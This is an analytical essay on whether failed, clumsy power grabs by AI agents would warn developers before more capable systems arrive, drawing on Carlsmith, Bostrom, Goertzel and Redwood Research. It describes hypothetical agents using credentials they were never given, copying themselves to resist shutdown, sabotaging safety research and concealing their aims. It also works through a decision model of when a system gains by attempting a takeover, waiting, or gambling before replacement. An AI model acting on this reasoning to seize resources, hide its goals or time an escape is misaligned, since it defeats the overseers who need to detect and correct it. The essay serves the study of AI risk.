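# Failed power grabs by AI systems with a narrow view of the world, as an early warning

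## The argument and the terms it uses

AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Some may come to seek money, access or computing power that nobody meant them to have. Most writing on this danger concerns systems that would seek power skilfully. A more hopeful argument is that some systems would try and fail in plain view, alerting their developers before systems able to succeed exist.

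In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to work through a large set of sales records by Friday. The agent runs on one machine, and the job is slow. In a configuration file, it finds a credential for the company's cloud account that would let it rent four hundred more machines. It plans to use them to finish on Wednesday, but it doesn't account for the bill. The cloud provider charges by the hour, and the unusual charge sets off an alert in the finance department. By the next morning, an engineer has revoked the credential and begun to read the logs. The agent has lost its access after one night of extra computing, and the company has learned that it will take resources nobody gave it.

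That case is imaginary, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a similar one on a smaller scale, in which a laboratory notices that an AI system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, contrasts this easy correction with a hard one, where a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. His report sets out a six-step argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He first put the chance at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The hope that failed power grabs will serve as a warning bears mainly on his fifth step, where scattered attempts to gain power grow until people can no longer reverse them.

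### Misalignment, and why so many goals make power useful

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In one of its examples, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody intended this output, and the report leaves open whether such cases foreshadow anything worse.

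Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour more narrowly, as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned, because its objective was the one its designers wanted. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a poor presentation.

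The cloud agent does a little of both. It is willing to use a credential that nobody gave it, which is the theft, and it fails to foresee the bill, which is the poor presentation. An engineer reading the logs the next morning sees both at once and could easily blame the whole episode on a malfunction.

Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's attempt to gain or keep resources, access or influence in ways its designers did not intend. Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the system does not try to extend its reach or keep its position. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

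The usual reason to expect an AI with a flawed objective to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to want the same few things. Money, computing power and continued operation, for example, help with almost any task. Carlsmith takes his list of these things from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. It includes self-preservation, protection of one's current goals, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith explained the same idea in terms of options, saying that an agent with more options is more likely to have one that achieves its goal.

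An OpenAI experiment shows the mechanism at a very small scale. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders learned to seize the ramp first and lock it in their room. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much the agents planned, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage such behaviour.

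Most people do not spend their lives pursuing power, which is an obvious counterexample. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

That reply already includes the concession that usefulness alone does not determine what an agent will do. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. Whether an agent seeks power also depends on its chance of success, how bad failure would be for it, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best legitimate alternative is. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, however much they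 would help.

Clumsy power grabs can happen because an agent can judge all of these things wrongly. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a system attempting a takeover sees a realistic chance of success, and that its view of its chances is at least "decently well-calibrated". He adds that one can relax the assumption. Relaxing it allows for an agent that rents four hundred machines without considering the bill.

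For a long time, the argument rested far more on reasoning than on cases. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the goals people set them, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. The debate can now draw on real incidents, above all the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

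### Strategic awareness, local and global

An agent needs some idea of what power would bring to seek it as part of a plan. Carlsmith calls this *strategic awareness*. A system has it when the models of the world it plans with are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping different forms of power over people and their environment.

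He gives two questions as a rough test. What would happen if I had access to more computing power? What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off? A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a person can, and would use the same knowledge to make its plans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is not strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the board.

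Carlsmith remarks that strategic awareness comes in degrees. The argument about failed grabs also depends on which parts of the world a system models well. The cloud agent, for example, might answer the two questions accurately about machines but leave out people. It might say that with more computing power, the job would finish on Wednesday. That is true, but it omits the invoice, the person who reads it and what that person does next. It might also say that if someone tried to turn it off, a copy on another machine would carry on with the job. That is also true, but it omits the engineer who finds the copy and the manager who then withdraws the agent from use across the company.

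*Local awareness* is strategic awareness limited to the system's immediate setting, such as what a credential or a server would let it do. It does not cover how people and institutions would respond. *Global awareness* also covers detection, shutdown, law, rivals and public reaction. The *counter-reaction* is everything that people do to notice, stop and reverse an AI system's attempt to gain power. A *clumsy attempt* is an attempt that fails because the system left the counter-reaction out of its plan or misjudged it.

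The division refines Carlsmith's remark about degrees. Read strictly, his test excludes clumsy systems, because a system that cannot foresee the engineer does not answer the question about shutdown as well as a person would. The failures that are supposed to serve as a warning therefore come from systems somewhat below the level at which his argument for catastrophe begins.

Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an older text that Carlsmith cites and attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes nearly the same division. It describes two points in the growth of an agent's understanding. At the first, the agent understands that it is a program running on a computer and will stop acting if the computer shuts down, so it may look for ways to prevent that. It might disable a switch, for example. At the second, it also understands that programmers could shut it down and that they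 have beliefs and goals of their own. It may then look for ways to keep them from forming the beliefs that would lead them to do it, for example by hiding its wish to disable the switch. Arbital ties a separate safety problem to each point and recommends solving each problem before systems reach that point. Global awareness covers more than the second point, since courts, competitors and newspapers also take part in the counter-reaction, and an agent might model its own programmers well and the rest of society badly.

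Language models are a harder case, because they learn from text that describes invoices, audits and arrests at length. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit a system's understanding of its strategic situation. A current model can explain what a finance department does about an unexpected charge. But under Carlsmith's definition, even a language model with a sophisticated picture of the world would not count as strategically aware unless it used that picture in making plans. In today's agents, local awareness will therefore often mean that the agent knows what a finance department does but leaves it out of the plan. This makes local awareness easier to find in practice, and perhaps less durable, since a system can presumably start using knowledge it already has faster than it can acquire new knowledge.

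### The five premises

With these terms the argument takes five steps.

1. AI systems acquire local awareness before they acquire global awareness.
2. Some systems that have local awareness and misaligned objectives attempt to gain power.
3. Most of these attempts fail, and people notice them.
4. Developers read the attempts correctly, as misaligned power-seeking and not as ordinary malfunction.
5. Developers repair the cause, or stop, before systems with global awareness exist.

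If all five hold, then by the time developers can build a system that understands society well enough to succeed at a power grab, they will have either removed what would have led it to attempt one or decided not to build it.

The argument depends on each premise. If local awareness did not come first, and a system learned how people respond to theft at the same time as it learned what theft would gain, there would be no clumsy phase, and the earliest attempt might come from a system with good reason to expect success. The extreme form of this is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while weak and pursues its own aims once it is too strong to stop. The opposite scenario, in which a misaligned system gives itself away before it can deceive well, is called the sordid stumble.

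Systems with local awareness might also never attempt a power grab. Carlsmith thinks it possible that training, which will select strongly against observable power-seeking, also produces systems that never search for plans for gaining power. He would count that as great news if it carried over to far more capable systems. If it did not, developers would have mistaken a few years without attempts for proof of safety.

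The argument requires both that attempts fail and that other people see them fail. Carlsmith's self-copying program is no use as an early warning if people cannot find the copies, because by then they are already dealing with the emergency. A failure that nobody sees is no use either. If the cloud credential had expired a week earlier, the provider would have refused the agent's request, and the only trace might have been one line in a log that no one reads.

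Developers need to diagnose a failed power grab correctly because the diagnosis determines what they fix. If the engineer concludes that the agent misunderstood a configuration file, she will delete the file and put the agent back to work with the same disposition. Even a correct diagnosis does not by itself satisfy the argument's last premise, because a developer who fully understands the warning may still run out of time, or may act on it while a competitor carries on.

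The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith cautioned that anyone reluctant to be confident about any single one of his own six premises will reach a low total simply because there are many of them, and that the number of steps in an argument can be arbitrary. The same caution applies here.

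The premises also differ in how much they require. People don't have to notice and correctly interpret every attempt. If agents make hundreds of clumsy attempts in a year, a handful of well-documented ones may be enough to establish what is going on. Repair, however, has to cover every developer able to build a system with global awareness, because one exception could undo the work of the rest. If a premise fails, only this route to safety is lost. Developers might still discover bad objectives through testing or by examining a system's internal workings, without waiting for it to attempt anything.

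### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in a system too weak to do irreversible harm. This definition comes from Carlsmith, who thinks such events are plausible. He argues that weaker systems are easier to correct, and also more likely to misbehave where they will be corrected, because they are worse than more strategic systems at anticipating correction. His examples are systems that lie to people, break out of contained environments, get unauthorised access to resources or manipulate the channels through which they receive reward.

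A clumsy attempt is a warning shot only if someone sees it. Warning shots can also come from experiments. Carlsmith expects researchers to put much effort into deliberately provoking power-seeking in enclosed settings they are confident they can control. He notes that some warnings require a fairly sophisticated system. An AI that behaves well during testing while planning to seek power after release must already have a model of itself, of the people around it and of the difference between testing and release. A language model that merely states something false does not meet that standard.

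Other writers use the phrase more loosely. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay arguing for a halt to the development of more capable AI, applies it to any event that could move society to act, and discusses pandemics and infrastructure attacks in which people misuse AI. *Warning shots*, another 2026 essay, reports that many people imagine a Chernobyl-scale disaster in which an AI is out of control and many people die, though it counts the Hugging Face incident as a less harmful example. The narrow sense is the useful one for the five premises, because a pandemic caused by a terrorist would reveal little about what AI systems do when they find an exposed credential.

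Other things equal, Carlsmith prefers early warning shots to late ones. Early ones come from systems that people can control more easily, and they give researchers and governments more time to work out what happened and respond. But he rejects the idea that gradual progress makes warning shots sufficient, for three reasons. First, people may recognise a problem without solving it, and some apparent solutions are only "band-aids" that change the behaviour people observe. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems' underlying objectives have not improved. Third, some developers may continue despite the warnings, because they think the risk is smaller or are more willing to take it for profit or advantage.

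The three concern what people conclude from the early failures and how long the failures continue, not whether they will happen. However, Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the period of overt attempts could be very short or never occur.

The optimistic version he is answering comes from a 2020 quote by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic" and then, "presumably or hopefully", stop building systems that keep failing in the same way. He acknowledged that there were no examples yet.

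Garfinkel's version of the argument links gradual progress to visible trouble without describing a half-capable system. The distinction between local and global awareness explains that the trouble becomes visible because the system can already recognise an opportunity but cannot yet foresee the response. The distinction also makes the optimism easier to test, since gradual progress in general ability would not help much if both kinds of awareness arrived together.

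*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees most sharply. It argues that an AI able to defeat humanity is "not the sort of AI that makes clumsy mistakes". Defenders of the five premises can accept that, because they expect the mistakes from weaker systems. The dispute is over whether a weak system's failure reveals anything about a strong one. It does if both come from the same training methods and those methods instil the same disregard for limits. But the supplement predicts that after a disaster, AI companies will conclude that the system was too dumb and that the remedy is a more intelligent and more aware one. For the cloud agent, that would mean teaching it about invoices, which would make its next attempt harder to catch.

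## Why a system with a narrow view would attempt a grab that fails

The cloud agent rented four hundred machines because its plan ended when the machines started up. If the plan had included the bill and the engineer, the rental would have looked like a bad idea. A small model of the decision can make this more exact and calculate how much an agent has to learn about people before it stops attempting such grabs. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

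### A model of the decision

Suppose a system can either carry on with its work or attempt a grab. If the grab succeeds, the system gains *G*. If it fails, the system loses *L*, meaning whatever it would have kept by behaving, such as its access and its continued operation. Write *p* for the system's estimate of its chance of success. A system that weighs gain and loss by their chances makes the attempt when

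*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A grab succeeds only if the technical step works and people then fail to notice or undo it. In the cloud case, the technical step works if the provider accepts the credential and the machines start. If the technical step works with probability *s*, and people then notice and reverse the grab with probability *c*, the true chance of success is *s*(1 − *c*).

The system doesn't know its true chance of success. It estimates that chance as *s*(1 − *ac*), where *a*, between 0 and 1, is its awareness of the counter-reaction. At *a* = 0 it has only local awareness and assumes that once a credential works, the grab has succeeded. At *a* = 1 it correctly predicts how people will react.

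With *s* = 0.8, *c* = 0.9, *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 5/15, or 0.33. The true chance of success is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, far too low to justify an attempt.

| Awareness (*a*) | Estimated chance | True chance | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.08 | About to stop |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.08 | No |
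| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |

Unaware of the counter-reaction, the system expects to gain an average of 7 per attempt (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), but it actually loses an average of 3.8. Of 50 attempts, about 10 will fail for technical reasons, people will reverse 36, and 4 will succeed.

The attempts stop once *a* passes about 0.65. At that point the system still overestimates its chances by a factor of four, but it has learned just enough about people to see that it would probably lose. Nothing else about it has changed, so it would still gain as much from a successful grab and would attempt one if the odds were good. A developer who counted 50 attempts in one year and none in the next could easily believe that somebody had fixed the problem.

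A fully aware system would start trying again only when its true chance of success rose above 0.33. With *s* at 0.8, *c* would have to fall below 0.58, meaning that people who used to catch nine in ten of the grabs that worked technically would now catch fewer than six in ten. Between stopping and starting again, the system does nothing visible. This period could be long, depending partly on how fast awareness grows.

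*Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 essay from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, describes a fictional system in this silent period. In March 2028, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q wants to seize power but knows it has no reasonable chance. It finds several security holes in its data centre but doesn't use them, because nothing it could achieve through them is worth the risk of getting caught. It does sabotage some safety research in ways that are hard to check. Its developers never learn what it wants, and in December they deploy a more capable successor, which later takes over.

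### Whether AI systems decide like this

The model assumes that systems act on their estimates of their chance of success and that these estimates are too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested both assumptions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered language models a series of nine contracts, each for a small programming task. A language model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its code worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. *G* and *L* are equal here, so accepting makes sense whenever the chance of success is above one half. They picked tasks so that each language model had an even chance of being able to do the next one, and they ran 512 series.

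The models' choices were more or less rational given their estimated chances of success, but every model overestimated those chances. Each kept predicting success more than half the time, even after failing about half of a run of contracts.

Some models learned to be careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, which is the ideal rate, although its stated confidence had fallen only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. The model got no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. So failure can make a system try less often without making it better at judging what it can do, much as the system in the illustration stops while still overrating itself. The models could also see their earlier contracts, whereas an agent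 that starts each job with no record of earlier ones would have nothing to learn from.

That experiment used small tasks, and the researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning to get a forecast before the answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder programming tasks and let agents inspect the code before giving a forecast. Each of three leading models of the time estimated whether an agent built on that same model would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99 per cent, but it succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks.

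In the model, a system that correctly puts *s* at 0.22 never attempts the grab, even if it forgets about people altogether, because 0.22 is already below the threshold. A system that believes *s* is 0.99 keeps trying until *a* reaches about 0.74. Of its 50 attempts, 39 would fail for technical reasons, people would reverse about 10, and perhaps one would succeed. A system can therefore blunder by overrating its own skill as well as by overlooking the engineer, and the resulting record would be mostly commands that didn't work.

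Gemini was the most overconfident, but the other two models also greatly overestimated their success. When they reviewed finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a success rate of 73 per cent when the true rate was 35 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 per cent when it was 27 per cent. The evidence on how confidence changes during a task is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues found that it usually fell for GPT and Claude, by about as much on tasks that would succeed as on those that would fail. Barkan and colleagues, who used different tasks and earlier models, found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went along. These results don't settle whether an agent in the middle of a grab would lose confidence and stop or press on.

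*Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, has newer figures from October. Every model tested was still overconfident. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. On a harder set of tasks, the models predicted less success, but their actual success fell further, and the gaps widened to 15 and 41 points. If that pattern carries over, overconfidence should be worse for a power grab than for routine work, since a grab is usually harder. The comparison also suggests that more capable models predict their own success more accurately, though Barkan and colleagues found a steady improvement only among Claude models.

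All of these studies measure only how well an AI model forecasts its own technical success. Their programming tasks include no opponent, such as a finance department, that could notice and respond. In the formal model's terms, the studies provide evidence about *s* but almost none about *a*. Barkan and colleagues propose a closer test, in which AI models would forecast whether they could slip harmful code past a monitor. Without such results, the claim that agents underrate the counter-reaction is an extrapolation from the fact that they underrate most other obstacles.

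This sort of misjudgement may also be easy to reduce. Kaddour and colleagues cut overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling some reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of checking whether a solution was correct. In one case the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85 per cent chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would discard the result and gave it 25 per cent, and the change did fail. The second reviewer had different instructions but no extra knowledge of software. Likewise, an agent that already knows what finance departments do might stop its attempts if it only got into the habit of asking what could go wrong.

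### Where the model is too simple

The model starts with a system that already wants *G* and is looking for ways to get it, which may not be true of many systems. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the system also has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful.

The model also has no term for a system that sees a profitable grab and refuses to attempt it. Carlsmith suggests in the same essay that quite crude training might produce such refusals in weaker systems. A very powerful system could get around a rule against lying, because it would have many other ways to get what it wants. A weaker one may have only one or two, and if they all involve lying, the rule blocks them.

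Carlsmith argues in his 2021 report that weak systems have stronger reasons than capable ones to cooperate with people and make do with what people give them, because weak systems have a harder time getting power, keeping it and using it. In the model, such systems have a low *s* and a low *G*. But weakness deters a system only if the system knows that it is weak, and the forecasting studies give little reason to expect that.

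#### Underrating the loss

A system that misjudges people's response will probably misjudge *L* as well. The cloud agent might expect to lose the credential at worst, and not foresee that the manager will withdraw it from the whole company. If it believes *L* is 1 instead of 5, the threshold drops to 0.09, and the system keeps trying until *a* is about 0.98. If it puts *L* below about 0.87, it will try even when it knows exactly how likely people are to catch it.

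A higher penalty has the opposite effect. With *L* at 20, the threshold is 0.67 and attempts stop at an awareness of only 0.19. Developers can raise *L* on purpose. In Carlsmith's everyday comparison, he can hire Bob, who wants money for himself, because he pays Bob, keeps him away from the company bank account, and can count on the law to make theft unattractive. Such deterrence would also prevent harm from AI systems, but it would remove some of the early failures meant to serve as a warning, because a system that expects a severe penalty gives up once it knows even a little about detection.

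Systems can misjudge *G* too, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they misread how their evaluation would grade them.

#### Uneven abilities

The model does not tie *s* to *a*, and in real systems one may be high while the other is low. Practice at programming gives quick and clear feedback, because the code runs or it doesn't. Feedback on how a company responds to a theft is slow, rare and hard to score. Training could therefore plausibly produce agents that are excellent at getting into a server but poor at predicting what its owner will do next.

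Specialisation could widen the gap. Carlsmith discusses narrow systems mainly as a safety measure, since an AI that is good at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and strategy seems much less dangerous and could be just as useful for curing cancer. But he adds that a narrow system can still do great harm if its one skill is breaking into computers and copying itself. A grab by such a system would be close to the worst kind of clumsy attempt. With *s* at 1 and *a* at 0, the system is certain that it will succeed, although its real chance is 0.1. In the other nine cases in ten, people reverse the attempt, but they may have a great deal to clean up first.

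An agent with the opposite imbalance, good at reading people but poor with computers, would give hardly any warning. It would know that the break-in would fail and anger people, so if it wanted more power, it would look for someone to persuade.

#### Small grabs and mixed populations

Four of the 50 attempts in the illustration succeed. Success at this scale is not a catastrophe. An agent might use some extra machines for a night and finish the sales report early, on Wednesday, without anyone checking the bill. If the developers then reward the agent for finishing early, they strengthen the behaviour without having seen it.

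People are also less likely to notice a smaller grab, since four extra machines are much easier to miss than four hundred. Suppose a smaller grab reduces *G* and *L* in proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.33, and lowers *c* to 0.5. The true chance is then 0.4, which is above the threshold, so even a fully aware system would go ahead. Greater awareness may therefore lead to smaller grabs instead of none, which is worse for anyone relying on the failures as a warning.

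The sharp stop at 0.65 is also artificial because developers run many agents, in many versions and with different instructions, and their awareness will vary. If awareness is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the average is 0.8, well past the stopping point, but one agent in eight is still below 0.65 and attempts a grab. The first attempts in any population will tend to come from the agents that most overestimate their chances. This helps the warning argument, because a few badly mistaken agents can reveal a disposition that better-informed agents share but don't show.

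### Gambling against replacement

A system can also attempt a grab that it knows will probably fail. Take the same numbers with *a* = 1. The system correctly estimates its chance of success at 0.08 and does nothing, because it has *L* = 5 to lose. But *L* is what the system would have kept by behaving, and if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon, it won't keep much even if it behaves. Let *r* be the chance that they do so whether or not it misbehaves, and suppose that this reduces *L* to 5(1 − *r*). Once *r* is above about 0.83, a 0.08 chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile for the system.

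*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a short question posted to an online forum, uses this reasoning to argue that warnings are likely. An AI of roughly human ability whose goal requires getting rid of people would probably fail if it tried. But it "should shoot its shot while it can", because its developers may discard it as soon as they finish testing, it would gain an enormous amount if it succeeded, and more capable systems with different goals are on the way.

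*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a longer essay, develops the same idea. While the system waits, further training might change its goals by accident. The developers might also apply a new safety technique, or abandon the model because a better one has come out or because the board has fired the chief executive. A successor with different goals would be no better for the system than no successor, so it has to weigh this risk, which the essay calls "goal decay", against the improvement in its odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting a year would raise its chance of success from 8% to 30%. If its goals have a 50% chance of surviving the year, waiting gives it a 15% chance of achieving them, and it should wait. If they have a 20% chance of surviving, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, and it should act now. The essay concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker system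 than people expect, and may be easier to defeat.

According to the essay, the urgency would disappear if a system could manipulate its own training to protect its goals before it could attempt a takeover, because training would no longer put any pressure on it. Researchers call this manipulation gradient hacking. The essay leaves open which ability would come first.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a later report on whether models will fake good behaviour during training, has material for both sides. In one example, only the third of three generations of a model will be able to escape, and the first wants to make some odd data structure. Carlsmith asks what the first would gain by hiding this, since the third may not care about that data structure at all. He suggests that it might simply start making the data structure during training and let the developers modify it as a result. If so, a system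 that would lose out by waiting need not attempt a takeover. It can take the small thing it wants now, and its developers will see this just as they would see a failed takeover.

The more ambitious a system's goal, the more reason it has to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. Carlsmith imagines a system that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make 10^70 of them after a takeover, but only a dozen in training before someone stopped it. For that system, almost any chance of success is worth taking. A system that only wants at least one paperclip doesn't have this reason, because it can make one today. In the model, a fully aware system with *L* at 5 accepts a 0.08 chance of success only if *G* is above 57.5. Carlsmith also points out that inmates have less reason to plan an escape from a secure prison, especially if they have other things they would like to do.

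Redwood Research makes the most detailed case that a system like CoCo-Q would not attempt a grab, although it starts from nearly the same facts. The system has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it expects more capable systems to replace it. At 1 per cent, an attempt makes sense only if the gain is worth 99 times the loss, so even a system with little left to lose might decline. It could instead hope that its successors happen to share its goals, help them in the expectation that they will reward it later, or try to influence how its developers train them. Redwood Research thinks all three are poor options and proposes a fourth. The developers could offer to fund a foundation that looks after the system's interests, in exchange for its honest help, including showing them that it is misaligned.

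The disagreement is about whether the system has a better option than gambling or keeping quiet. A deal is a better option only if the system believes that people will honour it, and Redwood Research regards this as the main obstacle. Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* mention other options that don't depend on a formal offer. The system could trade with people openly, ask for legal rights, or argue for its values in writing that would survive its deletion. Developers could learn something about the system's aims from each of these without a failed attack.

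The same commenters disagree about how rational such a system would be. One expects some systems to break out early whether or not it makes sense, and others to wait when they shouldn't. Another replies that a system with even a 5 per cent chance of taking over would probably be thinking quite clearly, although he too expects reckless attempts from weaker systems. These views are compatible if the reckless attempts come first. On either view, gambles look less common than blunders, because a blunder requires only an opportunity and a bad estimate, while a system that gambles must understand its situation, have goals that reach well beyond its current task, expect to lose its chance, and see nothing better to do.

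Both *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* and Redwood Research suggest that developers could make successive models less likely to share goals by changing how they train each generation. An early model would then have less reason to wait and leave the power grab to a later one.

### What a blunder and a gamble reveal

The two kinds of failure are evidence of quite different things, though they can leave similar logs of an unauthorised login, some rented machines and an engineer shutting everything down.

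A blunder is weak evidence of how much the system wanted what it tried to take. With *a* at 0 and *L* at 5, any gain above 1.25 is enough to prompt an attempt, so a gain as small as finishing a report two days early might be enough. A gambler with the same *L* needs a gain above 57.5, which is 46 times as much. If developers establish that a system knew it would probably fail and tried anyway, they should conclude that it has very ambitious goals or believed it had almost nothing to lose.

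A gamble also casts doubt on the system's earlier good behaviour, and on that of other copies, because a system that understood the odds had probably been holding back for as long as that seemed worthwhile. There is less reason to suspect this after a blunder, since the agent may not have come across a credential before.

If the model is right, testers can tell the two agents apart by changing one belief at a time and rerunning the situation. First, they truthfully tell the agent that the finance department reviews every charge the next morning. An agent that had overlooked this lowers its estimated chance of success from 0.8 towards 0.08 and leaves the credential alone, while the gambler, which already knew, tries again. Then they tell the agent that the company will keep it running for another five years. This gives the gambler something to lose but makes no difference to the first agent,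 which wasn't thinking about its future. However, the gambler is also more likely to realise that it is being tested.

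## Whether visible blunders come before skilled concealment

If the cloud agent had thought about the engineer, it might have hidden its actions or waited for a better chance. The early-warning argument depends on systems with bad aims making visible mistakes before they learn to conceal what they are doing. Writers on AI have argued since 2014 about whether the mistakes would come first. Most of them were thinking of lying, and theft is a somewhat different case.

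### The treacherous turn

The best-known argument for expecting concealment starts with visible failures. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone that fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI systems in control. Engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI.

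Then a research group tests a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. By now the alarmists have been wrong for years, large industries want the product, and nobody will abandon decades of work when the results look this good. The researchers release the system, and it causes a disaster.

In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, a weak AI system behaves cooperatively, "increasingly so, as it gets smarter", and nothing in that behaviour reveals what it will do once it is strong.

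LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference entry, explains why a system with bad aims would cooperate at first. A weak agent gets more from trade and coordination than from a fight it would lose. It also benefits from seeming friendly, because worried programmers might shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies once the agent can take what it wants and resist being switched off. Until then it behaves just as a well-meaning system would, so observers cannot tell the two apart by their behaviour. In the decision model, this agent is the fully aware system whose chance of success is still below the threshold.

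Bostrom warns that a scheming system might not always hide and wait. If it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals, it might not care about its own survival. It might then malfunction on purpose, in a way that engineers find interesting or reassuring, so that they trust the next system more. This complicates the early-warning argument, because a visible blunder could be staged. But to stage the theft of cloud machines convincingly, a system would need a good understanding of how engineers read logs and what they conclude from them. It is therefore more reasonable to suspect very capable systems of staging a blunder than the half-informed ones that are supposed to provide the warning.

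In another of Bostrom's examples, the system has nothing to conceal until very late. Its developers give it the goal of making their project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A test for dishonesty a week earlier would have found none, because the system had not yet thought of the electrodes.

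The truck and drone failures at the start of the story are not warnings in the sense of the five premises. They are like the employee's poor presentation in Carlsmith's comparison, and more common sense does fix them. They make matters worse because people learn from them to trust intelligence as the remedy.

### The sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, wanted researchers to study the question in systems well below human intelligence. They could look for the conditions under which agents turn on their makers, and find out whether a closer relationship with their makers makes this less likely.

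Goertzel made a positive case in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His "Value Learning Thesis" concerns a system whose intelligence grows from below human level up to it. People consistently teach the system some variety of human values through real interactions. It has little computing power to spare beyond what their requests need. Goertzel thinks such a system will very probably come to act on those values, because acquiring them is "much easier than learning to fake them".

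He argues mostly from everyday experience. A web of lies quickly gets complicated, and people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely instead of pretending. He also suggests that human brains save effort by using some of the same machinery to be themselves and to simulate others, which works best when both share values. He allows that the thesis may hold for some AI designs and not others. In the 2016 journal article *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel called it "far from definitively proven", though more solid than Bostrom's premises.

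Richard Loosemore, whose work prompted the essay, had argued that bad aims would show up early. Suppose an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip, while fully understanding that this contradicts everything people mean by happiness. Loosemore asks why such a system would not have behaved like that all along, writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks. Bostrom's example of an AI that aims to please its sponsor suggests an answer. Pleasing the sponsor and doing what the sponsor wants require the same behaviour until the system finds a way to do the first without the second, so success at ordinary requests does not show which of the two it is pursuing.

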